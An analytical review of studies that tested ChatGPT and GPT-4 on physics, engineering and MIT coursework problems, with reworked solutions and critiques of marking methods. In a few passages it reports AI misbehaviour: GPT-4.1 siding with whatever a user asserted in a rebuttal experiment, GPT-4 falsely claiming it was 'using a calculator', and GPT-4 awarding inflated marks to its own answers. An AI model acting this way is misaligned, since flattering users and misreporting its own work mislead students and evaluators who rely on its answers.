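Wang and colleagues' count of ChatGPT's errors does not fit either of Bralin and Rebello's explanations for the gap very well. Bralin and Rebello say that ChatGPT solved only 2 of the 24 problems without full data because it failed to make reasonable assumptions about the missing numbers. They also blame language models' weakness with numbers and formulae.

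| Result with the plain instruction | Well-specified (16) | Under-specified (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 10 | 2 |
| Modelling error (a wrong picture of the situation) | 2 | 12 |
| Assumption error (an unreasonable value for missing data) | 0 | 8 |
| Calculation error | 4 | 2 |

Only 8 of ChatGPT's 22 failures on under-specified problems were assumption errors. Solving all eight would have raised its score to 10 out of 24 (42%), still well below the 62.5% it scored on well-specified problems. Solving the twelve modelling failures instead would have raised it to 14 out of 24 (58%), nearly closing the gap. Calculation errors were more common among the well-specified problems, so weak arithmetic cannot explain why ChatGPT did worse on under-specified ones.

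Missing data may have mattered a good deal, since eight failures out of 24 come to 33 points of the 54-point gap. Correcting them would leave 21 points, which could easily be chance with so few problems (Fisher's test, p = 0.33). The table is just as consistent with missing data and harder modelling both playing a large part.

The labels are also limited because each failure gets only one. A solution that models the situation wrongly could contain a bad assumption too, and correcting one of these errors might not have made the answer right. Missing data might even cause some modelling errors. In the skyscraper problem, ChatGPT left out the weight of the concrete slab and piles. Calculating that weight requires the density of concrete, which the problem doesn't give. Wang and colleagues count the omission as a modelling error, and it may well be one, but ChatGPT might have included the slab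 if the problem had given the density.

The two groups also covered different physics. All four torque problems were under-specified, and ChatGPT got the situation wrong in every one, under both instructions. Torque problems and those that Wang and colleagues list under angular motion made up 10 of the 24 under-specified problems, compared with 2 of the 16 well-specified ones. This is a confound, since ChatGPT may have been worse at rotation whether or not it had the data. But torque alone cannot explain the gap, because without the four torque problems the under-specified score is still only 2 out of 20.

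Difficulty is harder to rule out, because Wang and colleagues give no student scores for the forty problems. If students also found the under-specified problems much harder, part of the gap would come from difficulty that affects people too. That seems quite likely given how the course works. Burkholder and colleagues write that the main homework problems in the earlier course were complex and required students to look for unknown information and decide how to model a real system. Problems that Burkholder wrote to practise all of this will often both lack data and be hard to picture.

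Burkholder and colleagues report that their students' problem-solving scores rose from 45% to 55% over the ten-week course. Students earned credit for steps such as planning and checking on three homework problems, so their scores are not comparable with ChatGPT's percentages. The scores still suggest that students found this kind of problem difficult even with instruction.

A better test would use the same problem with and without the data. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes how to make such pairs from mathematics problems by deleting a sentence that contains numbers and automatically checking that the problem has become unsolvable. The topic and the underlying mathematics stay the same, so a difference in the answers is much easier to attribute to the missing sentence. The researchers wanted to train models to reply that the information is insufficient, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted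 a sensible estimate.

Working in the other direction would have been easier for the forty physics problems. Wang and colleagues could have added the missing figures to the 24 under-specified problems and asked ChatGPT again. If ChatGPT had then solved about 15 of them, the same rate as for the well-specified group, missing data would be the natural explanation for its earlier failures. If it had still failed most of them, modelling would be the main difficulty.

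In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used matched problems to study a different weakness. They changed one condition in a problem about the atmosphere so that the usual method no longer worked, then looked at cases where the model had solved the original. Across nine combinations of model and setting, the failure rate on the altered problems ranged from 36% for weaker models down to 3%. These failures probably come from the changed condition, because the model had already solved the original, a check that the 2023 comparison lacks.

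### Limits that the researchers state

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no second person marked all the answers independently. They say they followed normal practice for physics coursework, where one knowledgeable person marks each solution, and that working closely together reduced the risk of bias. This defence is reasonable for most of the well-specified problems, where the final answer is a number to check. It is weaker for the error labels and for judgements about which assumptions are reasonable, since two physicists could easily disagree on them.

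The paper also mentions the single attempt per instruction as a limitation. This matters a lot for any one problem but less for the overall gap. Repeated runs would probably have changed a few results in each group, but if the success rates were really similar, a first run would be very unlikely to produce 10 out of 16 and 2 out of 24.

OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT during the study, so the results come from whichever versions were on the website between May and August 2023. Wang and colleagues call for continued testing as the models change.

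The study is difficult for outsiders to repeat exactly, because the paper prints only six of the forty problems in full. The full set is still used as homework, and the researchers provide it only on request. Keeping the rest private makes later models less likely to train on them, but it also means that most later studies test similar questions instead of the same ones.

### The advice to teachers

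Wang and colleagues suggest that students ask ChatGPT only to identify the concepts behind a physics problem. Students often struggle with this step and look instead for an equation with the right variables, while ChatGPT consistently listed the relevant concepts at the start of its solutions, even when the rest was wrong. The researchers warn that it may go on to produce a fluent but wrong solution, so teachers should explain where it tends to fail. The suggestion is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' general impression. They did not score the concepts separately or test whether students learn more this way.

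Under the proposed division of labour, people would model the situation and estimate the missing data or plan how to collect it. AI would search its wide knowledge for the relevant physics and solve the well-specified parts. Physics courses should therefore give students more practice in breaking a messy real problem into pieces that a tool like ChatGPT can handle. This division fits the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 was weakest at modelling and making assumptions. People would still need to check some of the calculations, because GPT-4 failed 6 of the 16 problems that supplied all the data, four of them through calculation errors.

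To limit cheating, Wang and colleagues recommend authentic problems, which have real settings and leave some data out, for homework and exams that ChatGPT cannot solve alone. Its score of 2 out of 24 on such problems supported this advice in the summer of 2023, although the result depended on the weaknesses of one model. The study does not show that deleting a few numbers from a textbook exercise would have stopped ChatGPT, since more than half of its failures on under-specified problems came from getting the situation wrong. Problems that are hard to picture probably prevented cheating better than problems that only leave out a value ChatGPT could supply, such as the density of seawater.

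Problems that leave out data are harder to use in exams. In the earlier course that Burkholder and colleagues describe, the teachers left data out of the homework but supplied all of it in the quizzes, because students had found it stressful to look up or estimate numbers during even a low-stakes test.

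## How ChatGPT went wrong in the forty problems

Wang and colleagues attribute 14 of ChatGPT's 28 first-round failures to modelling errors, eight to assumption errors and six to calculation errors. They describe some of the problems in enough detail for a reader to rework them and check how far off ChatGPT was and whether the label fits.

### Wrong pictures of the situation

One problem concerns the Millennium Tower, a San Francisco skyscraper known for sinking and leaning. It asks for the approximate force that each foundation pile must supply to keep the tower from sinking. The tower weighs about 7 tons per square foot of its 20,000-square-foot base and stands on a 10-foot-thick concrete slab. The slab rests on 950 friction piles, which are concrete pillars that the surrounding sand grips along their sides. Each pile is 14 inches square and 80 feet long.

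ChatGPT multiplied 7 tons by 20,000 to get 140,000 tons, or 280 million lb, and divided by 950. Its answer was about 295,000 lb per pile. But the piles also have to carry the slab, and the sand has to hold up the piles themselves:

F = (W_building + W_slab)/950 + W_pile

The only missing figure is the density of concrete, which is roughly 150 lb per cubic foot.

| Part | Weight | Force per pile |
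|---|---|---|
| Building | 280,000,000 lb | 294,700 lb |
| Slab (200,000 cubic feet) | 30,000,000 lb | 31,600 lb |
| One pile (109 cubic feet) | 16,300 lb | 16,300 lb |
| Total | | about 343,000 lb |

ChatGPT's answer is 14% too low, but whether that makes it wrong is debatable, because the problem only asks for an estimate. The 7 tons is rounded and could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5, which would move the answer by up to about 21,000 lb either way. The base area is approximate too. A reader might also think that the 7 tons already include the slab, since it is part of the foundation. In that case ChatGPT left out only the piles' own weight, and its answer is 5% too low.

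Even so, the researchers had good reasons to mark it wrong. Rounded inputs can make an estimate too high or too low, but leaving out concrete always makes it too low, which is the more dangerous error for a foundation. ChatGPT also didn't use the slab thickness or pile dimensions given in the problem. Someone who saw only the figure of 295,000 lb would have less reason to reject it.

The dresser problem is a clearer example of a modelling error. ChatGPT persistently failed to identify the pivot point, the edge around which the dresser turns as it falls. Wang and colleagues do not print ChatGPT's solution, but a worked version shows why the pivot matters.

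A climbing child tips the dresser forwards around the front edge of its base. The child's weight C acts at a distance x in front of that edge and turns the dresser forwards. The dresser's own weight W acts at its centre, half its depth d behind the edge, and holds it down. The wall mount pulls back on the top, at height h, with a force T. When the turning effects balance:

C·x = W·d/2 + T·h, so T = (C·x − W·d/2)/h

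Suppose a 50 lb child hangs 1.5 feet in front of a 70 lb dresser that is 1.5 feet deep and 4 feet high. The mount has to pull with a force of (75 − 52.5)/4, or about 5.6 lb. A real mount would need to be stronger, since open drawers shift some of the dresser's weight forwards. If the drawers moved its centre of mass all the way to the front edge, the force would rise to about 19 lb, and a bouncing child would increase it further.

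If the solver picks the back edge of the base as the pivot, both weights seem to tip the dresser forwards, and the answer becomes (150 + 52.5)/4, or about 51 lb, which is nine times too large. Whatever the numbers, the equation also wrongly implies that a heavier dresser needs a stronger mount.

A solver can take torques about any point, including the back edge, as long as the sum includes every force. When the dresser is about to tip, the floor pushes up on its front edge with a force equal to the combined weight of the dresser and child. With that push included, the answer is again 5.6 lb. The front edge is more convenient because the floor's push exerts no torque about it. So a solver who picks the wrong pivot has usually also left out a force.

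In the elevator problem, ChatGPT correctly supplied the height of the Salesforce Tower, which the problem had left out. The researchers still recorded a modelling error, without explaining what was wrong with ChatGPT's model of the ride. This is some of the better evidence that missing data was not ChatGPT's only difficulty with under-specified problems.

ChatGPT also made modelling errors on two well-specified problems, one about a spinning ball and one about a marble rolling up a ramp. It treated the marble as a block that does not rotate. A rolling marble's spin adds 40% to the energy of its forward motion, so the marble climbs 40% higher than a block that slides without friction at the same starting speed.

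ChatGPT made another modelling error in a problem about a squid that propels itself by squirting out water. It did not subtract the mass of the ejected water from the mass of the squid. If that water made up a fifth of the total mass, the squid would move off 25% faster than ChatGPT's method predicts.

### Rolling or sliding on a ramp

ChatGPT solved the marble problem on the second try, so a single attempt is poor evidence of how often it confuses rolling with sliding. Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn (2025), in *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model*, studied the choice between rolling and sliding more systematically by giving GPT-4 many versions of a standard problem about an object released on a ramp. They changed the object, the verb and the description of the ramp. *Going Down an Incline with ChatGPT*, a 2024 poster from the same project, describes 34 versions with five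 responses to each, 170 in all. The wording was deliberately sparse, so GPT-4 had to make several assumptions.

The physics is short. An object that starts from rest at height h turns its potential energy into forward motion and, if it rolls, into spin as well. Its speed at the bottom is

v = √(2gh/(1 + k))

where k is 0 for an object that slides without friction, 2/5 for a solid ball that rolls and 2/3 for a thin hollow ball that rolls. With a ramp 1 metre high, the speeds are 4.4, 3.7 and 3.4 metres per second. The object's mass and size make no difference, so the main thing the solver has to decide is how the object moves.

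In *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem*, Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap (2024) found that nearly half of GPT-4's responses agreed with those of experts. That seems low for such a familiar problem, although some of the versions described physically impossible situations. Twenty introductory physics students also disagreed with the experts, but in different places. GPT-4 was much less likely to treat a basketball as rolling than a "solid sphere", even though most people would picture a basketball rolling. This is probably because textbooks mostly mention solid spheres in problems about rolling, whereas a basketball could appear in any kind of mechanics problem.

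GPT-4 generally did not state its assumptions, even when its answer was correct. Dunlap and colleagues see this as a shortcoming for teaching, since an expert instructor would be expected to state them. A student who copied such a solution would get the right number without learning when the method applies.

GPT-4 also usually failed to point out contradictions in the wording. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) describes how easily a contradiction can get into a question. In one item, a box slows down after someone stops pushing it across a horizontal floor. Translation into Somali and back changed this to a "smooth horizontal floor", which suggests there is no friction, although the rest of the question requires it. GPT-4 chose a wrong option in which the box keeps a constant speed for a while before slowing down.

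Dunlap and colleagues note that extra prompting could fix both weaknesses. They used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, a few months newer than the ones that solved the forty problems. A follow-up put a multiple-choice version of the ramp question to later models. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, asked for the speed of a basketball released on a wooden ramp 1 metre high and offered the three speeds above as options. They asked each model 40 times and treated the hollow ball as the most expert answer. The results for four of the seventeen models and settings show how much the answers varied:

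| Model | Rolls, hollow (3.4 m/s) | Rolls, solid (3.7 m/s) | Slides (4.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.5% | 10% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.5% | 87.5% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 treated the basketball as solid in 34 of 40 attempts. Asking again would usually have produced the same error and made the wrong speed look more convincing. GPT-4 likewise repeated wrong answers in West's test.

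In a second experiment, Dunlap and colleagues inserted a made-up earlier answer into the chat, followed by a user's objection in favour of a different option. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the hollow ball in 72% of these conversations, compared with 2.5% when it answered the bare question. When the hollow ball was one of the two options, GPT-5 nearly always chose it, whether it came from the made-up answer or the user's objection. It could apparently recognise the better option when it saw both, but it rarely came up with that option by itself.

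By contrast, when the disagreement was over whether a ball was hollow or solid, GPT-4.1 sided with the user every time, whichever the user preferred. Hints from a student who knows the answer would therefore make GPT-4.1 look better at modelling than it is, and a confused student could talk it out of a correct answer.

### Unreasonable values for missing data

ChatGPT was good at supplying published values, such as the speed of sound in water or the density of seawater. It did worse when it had to estimate something from everyday experience. In one problem, the solver has to find how long a driver going 10 mph should take to stop without throwing a coffee cup off the car's roof.

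Friction is the only thing slowing the cup down with the car, and it can slow the cup by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and roof. The mass of the cup cancels out. The shortest safe stopping time is therefore

t = v/(μg)

with v = 4.47 metres per second. The time varies as one over the friction coefficient, so halving the coefficient doubles the time.

| Friction coefficient | Shortest safe stop | Where the value comes from |
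|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.46 s | ChatGPT's first attempt, marked wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.76 s | ChatGPT's second attempt, marked right |
| 0.4 | 1.14 s | Low end of the researchers' typical range |

Wang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical coefficient of friction for ceramic or metal on metal, so they had grounds to reject a value of 1. ChatGPT did warn that the real time could be much longer if the friction was weaker than it had assumed. The researchers give it some credit for this, though a driver would still have the wrong time.

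Accepting 0.6 is generous. The problem asks how long the driver should take "to be sure the cup doesn't fly off", so a careful solver would use the lowest plausible coefficient. ChatGPT called 0.6 conservative, but it is the highest value in the researchers' range. If the true coefficient were 0.4, the cup would slide off when the driver stopped in 0.76 seconds. Neither of ChatGPT's solutions considered that a tall cup could tip over before it slid. At a coefficient of 0.6, this happens if the cup's centre of mass is higher than about 1.7 times the radius of its base.

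In the merry-go-round problem, someone pushes a merry-go-round for three seconds and then hops on, and the task is to work out how its speed changes. ChatGPT calculated a starting speed of about 14 mph. The researchers call this unreasonable because the American consumer safety regulator puts the safe speed at around 9 mph. A safety guideline does not limit how fast people can push, but the figure is still doubtful because someone pushing at the rim would have to be running at 14 mph by the end of the three seconds, which is close to a sprint for most people.

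How much the high estimate matters depends on which quantity has to be found. If the person lets go, stands still and then steps on, the merry-go-round slows by the same proportion whatever its starting speed, so the high estimate makes the speeds before and after the person steps on wrong but leaves the ratio between them correct.

### The floating duck

The most instructive assumption error came on a problem about a sea duck that floats on salt water with about 20% of its body submerged. The problem asks how thick a layer of crude oil would have to be to drown the duck. ChatGPT replied that it needed the duck's volume and density and the oil's density. When the researchers asked for reasonable estimates, it chose 950 kg/m³ for the duck, saying that most birds are slightly less dense than water.

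The problem already contains the information needed to work out the duck's density. By Archimedes' principle, a floating object displaces its own weight of water, so a duck with 20% of its volume under water has 20% of the water's density:

0.20 × 1,025 kg/m³ = 205 kg/m³

A duck with a density of 950 kg/m³ would float with 93% of its body under water, so ChatGPT's density estimate contradicted the 20% figure it had repeated in its first reply.

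The mistake also reverses the conclusion. ChatGPT put the density of crude oil at 850 kg/m³. A duck with a density of 950 kg/m³ would sink in that oil, but one with a density of 205 kg/m³ would float with about 24% of its body submerged, so it would not sink and drown, however thick the layer was. Real oil spills do kill seabirds, partly by ruining the waterproofing of their feathers. The paper does not include the instructor's answer, so it is unclear whether the question is a trick or was meant to involve some other effect.

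The researchers' own figure for the duck is also wrong. Both the preprint and the journal version give the density as approximately 260 kg/m³. That would mean either that about 25% of the duck was under water or that the water had a density of 1,300 kg/m³, and neither fits the problem.

ChatGPT's answer is still wrong despite this slip, because its value of 950 is far from both figures and a duck at 260 would float in oil too. But anyone who used 260 as the reference answer would reject a correct solution of 205, since the two differ by more than a quarter. Ansari and colleagues call this kind of mistake a benchmark error. Five authors and the journal's reviewers missed it, even though one multiplication is enough to check it. The error may be only in the write-up, with the right number in the instructor's solution. Readers cannot tell, and they usually have even less information when benchmarks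 publish final answers without working.

### Calculation errors

Four of the six calculation errors were on well-specified problems, about hanging sculptures, a car collision, a truck hitch and a sump pump. The researchers print none of these solutions, but report that the errors ranged from arithmetic to trigonometry.

*How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) gives two reasons why a language model without a calculator makes such slips. First, the model often splits a long number into several tokens, so it does not handle the number as a whole. Second, it is weak at multiplying numbers with several digits. The paper cites a test by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, 4% of four-digit ones and none of the five-digit ones.

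*Tokenization counts* (2024) shows how much the splitting can matter in addition. If a model reads numbers from the left in groups of three digits, 8,302,080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When two seven-digit numbers add up to an eight-digit answer, the groups in the answer no longer line up with the groups in the question. When the answer was longer than the numbers being added, the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, a pattern too regular to come from random guessing.

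Getting the first digits right is often enough in physics. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two small versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Both confidently predicted the first digit but missed the last, which a person would find much easier because it only requires multiplying 2 by 2. The first digit depends only on the rough size of the answer, which a model may be able to judge without doing the multiplication.

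GPT-4 could be very bad at exact multiplication and still have only six failures put down to calculation, partly because physics markers accept rounded answers. An error in the fifth digit does no harm, unlike one in the leading digits, a sign, a unit or a trigonometric function. Sines and tangents are a particular risk because a model without a calculator has to recall or approximate them, and the sine of 30 degrees will have appeared in its training text far more often than the sine of 37.4 degrees. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) cites earlier evidence that models calculate more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text.

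A model's written working does not always show how it got a number. In the same 2023 test, GPT-4 wrote that it was "using a calculator" to find logarithms, when it was only generating text. A student who read that could reasonably trust the result more than they should. Asking for step-by-step working fixed none of the six calculation errors, presumably because the model still did the arithmetic in each step unaided.

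The usual solution to arithmetic errors is to give the model a calculator or let it write and run code. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that language models are still unreliable at arithmetic on their own, but commercial chatbots have improved and often use tools for larger calculations. Later models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary physics homework. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, report that OpenAI's o4-mini was right 96% of the time on textbook problems without pictures.

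### A right answer that ignored the data

The horsepower problem has the opposite fault, because ChatGPT got credit for an answer it had not derived from the data. In the problem, James Watt watches a horse turn a mill wheel 144 times an hour. The wheel has a radius of 12 feet, and the horse pushes along the rim with a force of 800 newtons. The task is to derive the conversion from horsepower to kilowatts.

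Power is force times speed. The radius is 3.66 metres, so the horse walks 2π × 3.66, or about 23 metres, in each turn. At 144 turns an hour, its speed is 0.919 metres per second:

P = 800 × 0.919 ≈ 735 watts, or 0.735 kilowatts

The horse in the problem works at about 542 foot-pounds per second, or 735 watts. ChatGPT instead used the standard definition of one horsepower, 550 pounds lifted one foot every second, which is 746 watts. The two results differ by only 1.4%, but a marking program with a 1% tolerance would have rejected ChatGPT's answer if the reference was 735 watts.

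The stricter verdict seems fairer because the problem says "derive", and anyone can look up the conversion. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may prioritize its training data over new information in a problem. One case is weak evidence for that, and ChatGPT used the supplied figures when the researchers asked again with the step-by-step instruction. Still, this tendency would be much more harmful in a problem that deliberately changed a familiar constant.

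### Errors that fit two types

In several cases the researchers could reasonably have chosen a different label. For example, ChatGPT's answer to the Millennium Tower problem is exactly what a solver would get by assuming that concrete has zero density. The modelling label still fits better, because the answer doesn't mention the slab or the piles' weight and shows no attempt to find a density.

The case for changing the label is stronger for the duck problem. An assumption error is a bad value for something the problem leaves out, but the duck's density follows from the 20% figure. ChatGPT failed to use the fact that the duck's floating height determines its density, which is a mistake about the physical situation. The problem left out only the density of the oil, and ChatGPT's value for that was fine.

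The error in the coffee cup problem is harder to classify. ChatGPT wrote the correct friction formula and noted that it had no value for the coefficient. It then assumed that the cup would stay put as long as the car slowed at no more than g. The researchers infer a coefficient of 1 from this, and the inference is mathematically correct. But ChatGPT may have just used g as a convenient limit without choosing a coefficient, in which case the error is in its model of what holds the cup in place.

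The ramp problems are similarly ambiguous. A solver who treats a basketball as a sliding block may have the wrong picture of how it moves, or may be unreasonably assuming that the ramp has no friction. The calculation is the same either way, so classifying the error depends on the solver's explanation, which GPT-4 generally left out.

The journal version also lists misapplied physics principles as a possible cause of failure, separate from a misrepresented problem, but the results have no category for it. The marble and squid errors would both fit such a category. ChatGPT may have represented the rolling marble correctly but left the spin out of its energy equation. It may also have represented the squid squirting out water correctly but used the wrong mass. The distinction is useful to teachers because a student who pictures the situation wrongly needs a diagram, while one who leaves out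 a term needs practice with the equation.

The paper also has no separate category for ignoring supplied information, although ChatGPT did this in three of the six problems printed in full. It ignored the dimensions of the slab and piles, the 20% figure in the duck problem and Watt's figures for the horse. The researchers recorded the first as a modelling error, the second as an assumption error and the third as a correct answer.

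## Larger problem collections and engineering examinations, 2023 to 2024

From the summer of 2023, researchers tested chatbots on collections of hundreds or thousands of questions. Larger samples give more precise percentages and let researchers compare subjects, levels and question formats. But programs or other language models often marked the answers, and a flaw in the marking could distort a whole study.

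### Physics from school to university

Yeadon and Hardy (2023), in *The Impact of AI in Physics Education*, tested GPT-3.5 on 1,337 physics questions. The school questions came from GCSE and A-Level papers, which pupils in England usually sit at 16 and 18. The university questions came from four introductory textbooks.

| Level | Questions | Score with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE | 354 | 83.4% |
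| A-Level | 374 | 63.8% |
| Introductory university | 609 | 37.4% |

Differences in marking and question type probably contributed to the steep fall, along with harder physics. The school papers came with official mark schemes, which can give marks for correct steps even when the final answer is wrong. The textbooks had no mark schemes, so Yeadon and Hardy gave half marks for nearly correct answers to questions from one book and marked answers from the other three simply right or wrong. More than 99% of the university questions were numerical, which put a model with no calculator at a disadvantage.

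A separate test of 5,000 calculations showed how large that disadvantage could be. GPT-3.5 got 52.3% of sums with two numbers exactly right, and 75.8% to within 5%. On squares, square roots, logarithms, sines and cosines, it got 38.1% exactly right and 63.2% to within 5%. It had particular trouble with sines and cosines of numbers with more than one digit, which are common in problems about slopes and forces.

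Yeadon and Hardy tried three prompts: the question alone, the question after some worked examples, and a follow-up request to check the answer and shorten it if possible. The differences in overall score were not statistically significant at any level. They advise teachers not to spend time teaching prompting techniques for physics questions.

They also asked GPT-3.5 to mark its own answers using the official solutions. It returned a usable mark only 63.4% of the time. On the answers it marked, it awarded 95% of the available marks on average, while human markers awarded 52%. Its marks matched the human marks about half the time, but this is weak evidence that it can mark well, because it gave nearly every answer full marks.

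*Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models* (Yeadon and Halliday, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, by then no longer OpenAI's best model, with GPT-4 on exams from a British physics degree. GPT-4 averaged 49.4%, above the 40% pass mark, and GPT-3.5 averaged 38.6%, just below it. The academics who mark the students' papers also marked the models' answers. Scores showed no clear trend from the first year to the master's year, so the decline between school and university did not simply continue as the courses got harder.

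*Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* (2024) reports a score of 80% on coursework from an online tutoring system but only 36% on one of the exams. Even GPT-4 regularly failed multi-step questions in several modules, though it did very well on questions that asked for a general description of the universe.

### Textbook and Olympiad problems

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. It was compiled by a different team from the one behind the forty-problem study. Every answer is a single number, and responses within 5% of the reference answer are marked correct. The researchers avoided multiple choice so that models could not guess from a list.

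One problem asks how much energy an ideal radiator at 298 kelvin, about room temperature, gives off as blue light (450 nm) compared with red light (700 nm). The solver needs Planck's formula for the energy at each wavelength λ and temperature T:

ratio = (λ_red/λ_blue)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ_red·kT) − 1)/(e^(hc/λ_blue·kT) − 1) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

Here h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. The ratio is tiny because objects at room temperature give off very little visible light, and much less blue than red. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 found the right formula but miscalculated the ratio as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. When asked to write a Python program instead, it left the arithmetic to the computer but put a wavelength in the wrong place. The result was about 4 × 10³³, which would mean that a cold lamp gives off far more blue light than red.

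The average scores on the problems without pictures show no prompt that was best for every model:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.6% | 33.8% | 41.0% |
| Step by step | 12.2% | 28.5% | 42.4% |
| Step by step, with worked examples | 12.0% | 30.4% | 39.5% |
| Worked examples, with Python | 19.9% | 43.2% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 got the best score in the study, 43.2%, when it used Python, but GPT-4 Turbo did much worse with Python than without it. With Python, GPT-4 scored between 23% and 34% on the three physics books and 68% on statistics. On problems with pictures, the best average was 13.8%, which GPT-4 got using Python and text descriptions of the images.

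Wang, Hu and colleagues also classified GPT-3.5's errors. Two students marked where and why 112 wrong solutions failed. The researchers used these notes to draw up a list of ten skills, including calculation, spatial perception, causal reasoning and spotting necessary assumptions. GPT-3.5 then assigned each wrong solution to one missing skill, and people checked its labels and discarded about a fifth.

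Step-by-step prompting cut the share of errors due to calculation from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share due to causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. The researchers conclude that prompts which improve one skill can harm another. They may be right, but these figures are shares of the wrong answers, so when one share falls, the others combined must rise. Each wrong solution also gets only one label, as in the forty-problem study, so removing a calculation error may just expose a reasoning error that was already there.

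Olympiad problems were even harder. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 problems from international and Chinese competitions and from practice papers for China's college entrance exam. Of these, 2,334 are physics problems, 84% of which include pictures. He, Luo and colleagues call most of the problems open-ended, meaning only that the solver writes an answer instead of choosing one. A program grades the answers by comparing numbers within a tolerance and using algebra software to check whether two formulas are equivalent.

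The best model was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It solved 10.7% of the physics problems and 21.7% of the mathematics problems. On physics problems without pictures it solved 16.2%, the same as the text-only GPT-4, so pictures account for only part of the difficulty. Later parts of competition physics problems often depend on earlier answers, but He and colleagues supplied those answers, so the low scores do not come from early mistakes carrying forward.

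The researchers read 67 of GPT-4V's failed physics solutions and found almost no numerical slips. The model more often confused concepts or introduced unnecessary variables. These errors look very different from GPT-3.5's on textbook problems, but the two results are compatible. GPT-4V was a stronger model, and a solution that starts from the wrong physics fails even if its arithmetic is correct.

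### Fifty courses at EPFL

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, tested chatbots on 5,579 questions from 50 of its courses, including physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*). The courses came from nine study programmes and covered roughly a third to two-thirds of the required courses in these programmes. The questions were in English and French. About 62% were multiple choice, and the rest needed a written answer.

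GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question under eight different prompts. GPT-4 averaged 55.9% with the question alone and 65.1% when asked to reason step by step. Taking the most common result from all eight prompts gave 65.8%, only 0.7 points above the step-by-step prompt's score. At least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions, which is a best-case figure like pass@4.

Scored on its most common result, GPT-4 reached 50% in all nine courses sampled from the physics bachelor's degree and in four of the five sampled from the first year of engineering. With a pass mark of 70%, it would have passed three of the physics courses and two of the engineering courses. A real student would also have had to pass labs and projects, which the study left out because they have no correct answer that is easy to mark. The study also excluded about 57% of the material originally collected,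 mainly because the questions included diagrams, figures or graphs.

GPT-4 marked the written answers, including its own, on a four-step scale worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0. To check its marking, 28 members of the teaching staff marked a sample of 3,732 answers. The two sets of marks differed by only 2.75 percentage points on average, partly because errors cancelled out. GPT-4 gave full marks less often than the staff did, but it gave 0.33 to 74% of the answers that the staff considered completely wrong.

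Staff and GPT-4 could differ much more in their marks for individual courses. In software engineering, staff gave GPT-4's step-by-step answers 62%, while GPT-4 gave them 86%. A gap that large could easily turn a fail into a pass, so the overall average is more reliable than the count of courses passed.

The models were weakest on mathematical derivations and strongest on text and code. GPT-4's answers were mostly or entirely wrong on some problems where students scored between 50% and 90%, and these problems usually involved derivations or long calculations. However, *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* found that ChatGPT handled derivations very well in an electromagnetism exam. The exam may have asked for standard results that appear in many textbooks, since a model can reproduce a familiar derivation much more easily than produce a new one.

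### The perfect score on MIT questions

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported that GPT-4 achieved a perfect score on a random selection of 288 MIT coursework and exam questions without images. The full collection had 4,550 question parts from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science.

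GPT-4 first answered each question without help, and GPT-4 then marked the answer from 0 to 5 against the official solution. Any question that scored below 5 went on to another round with a different prompt:

| Round | Questions solved so far |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 90% |
| Similar questions with answers as examples | 93% |
| Examples and step-by-step prompting | 95% |
| Criticising and revising its own answer | 97% |
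| Answering as several named experts | 100% |

The main flaw is that the attempts stopped once an answer matched the official solution. A student taking an exam can't keep submitting answers until one is marked right. On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing will find the right answer within four attempts by never repeating a guess. Borges and colleagues' figure of 85.1% also counts any question with at least one right answer, but they report it separately as a best case. Their 65.8% is closer to what a student with no knowledge of the subject could expect from the chatbot.

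The marking made this worse because each extra round gave GPT-4 another chance to accept a wrong answer, and it never rechecked an answer it had accepted. The paper's appendix also reports that GPT-4 solved 79% of 879 question parts that included images, at a time when the publicly available GPT-4 accepted only text. Some of those images may not have been needed, but the score is surprisingly high.

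The examples were another weak point. For each question, the researchers supplied the three most similar questions in the collection, with their answers. Many problems had several parts that shared an introduction, so the most similar question could easily be another part of the same problem.

Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, published a critique within days. They found that about 4% of the test questions could not be solved from the text that GPT-4 received. One asked for the delay through a circuit from an earlier part of the problem, but the circuit was missing. A perfect score on such a test is a sign of faulty marking or of answers leaking into the prompts. The students also found examples nearly identical to the question being tested. The researchers later withdrew the paper.

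GPT-4 scored 90% in the first round without retries or examples, but it marked its own answers. That score is far above the 55.9% it got with the plain prompt at EPFL, though the questions were different. The withdrawn paper is poor evidence that GPT-4 could solve nine out of ten such questions.

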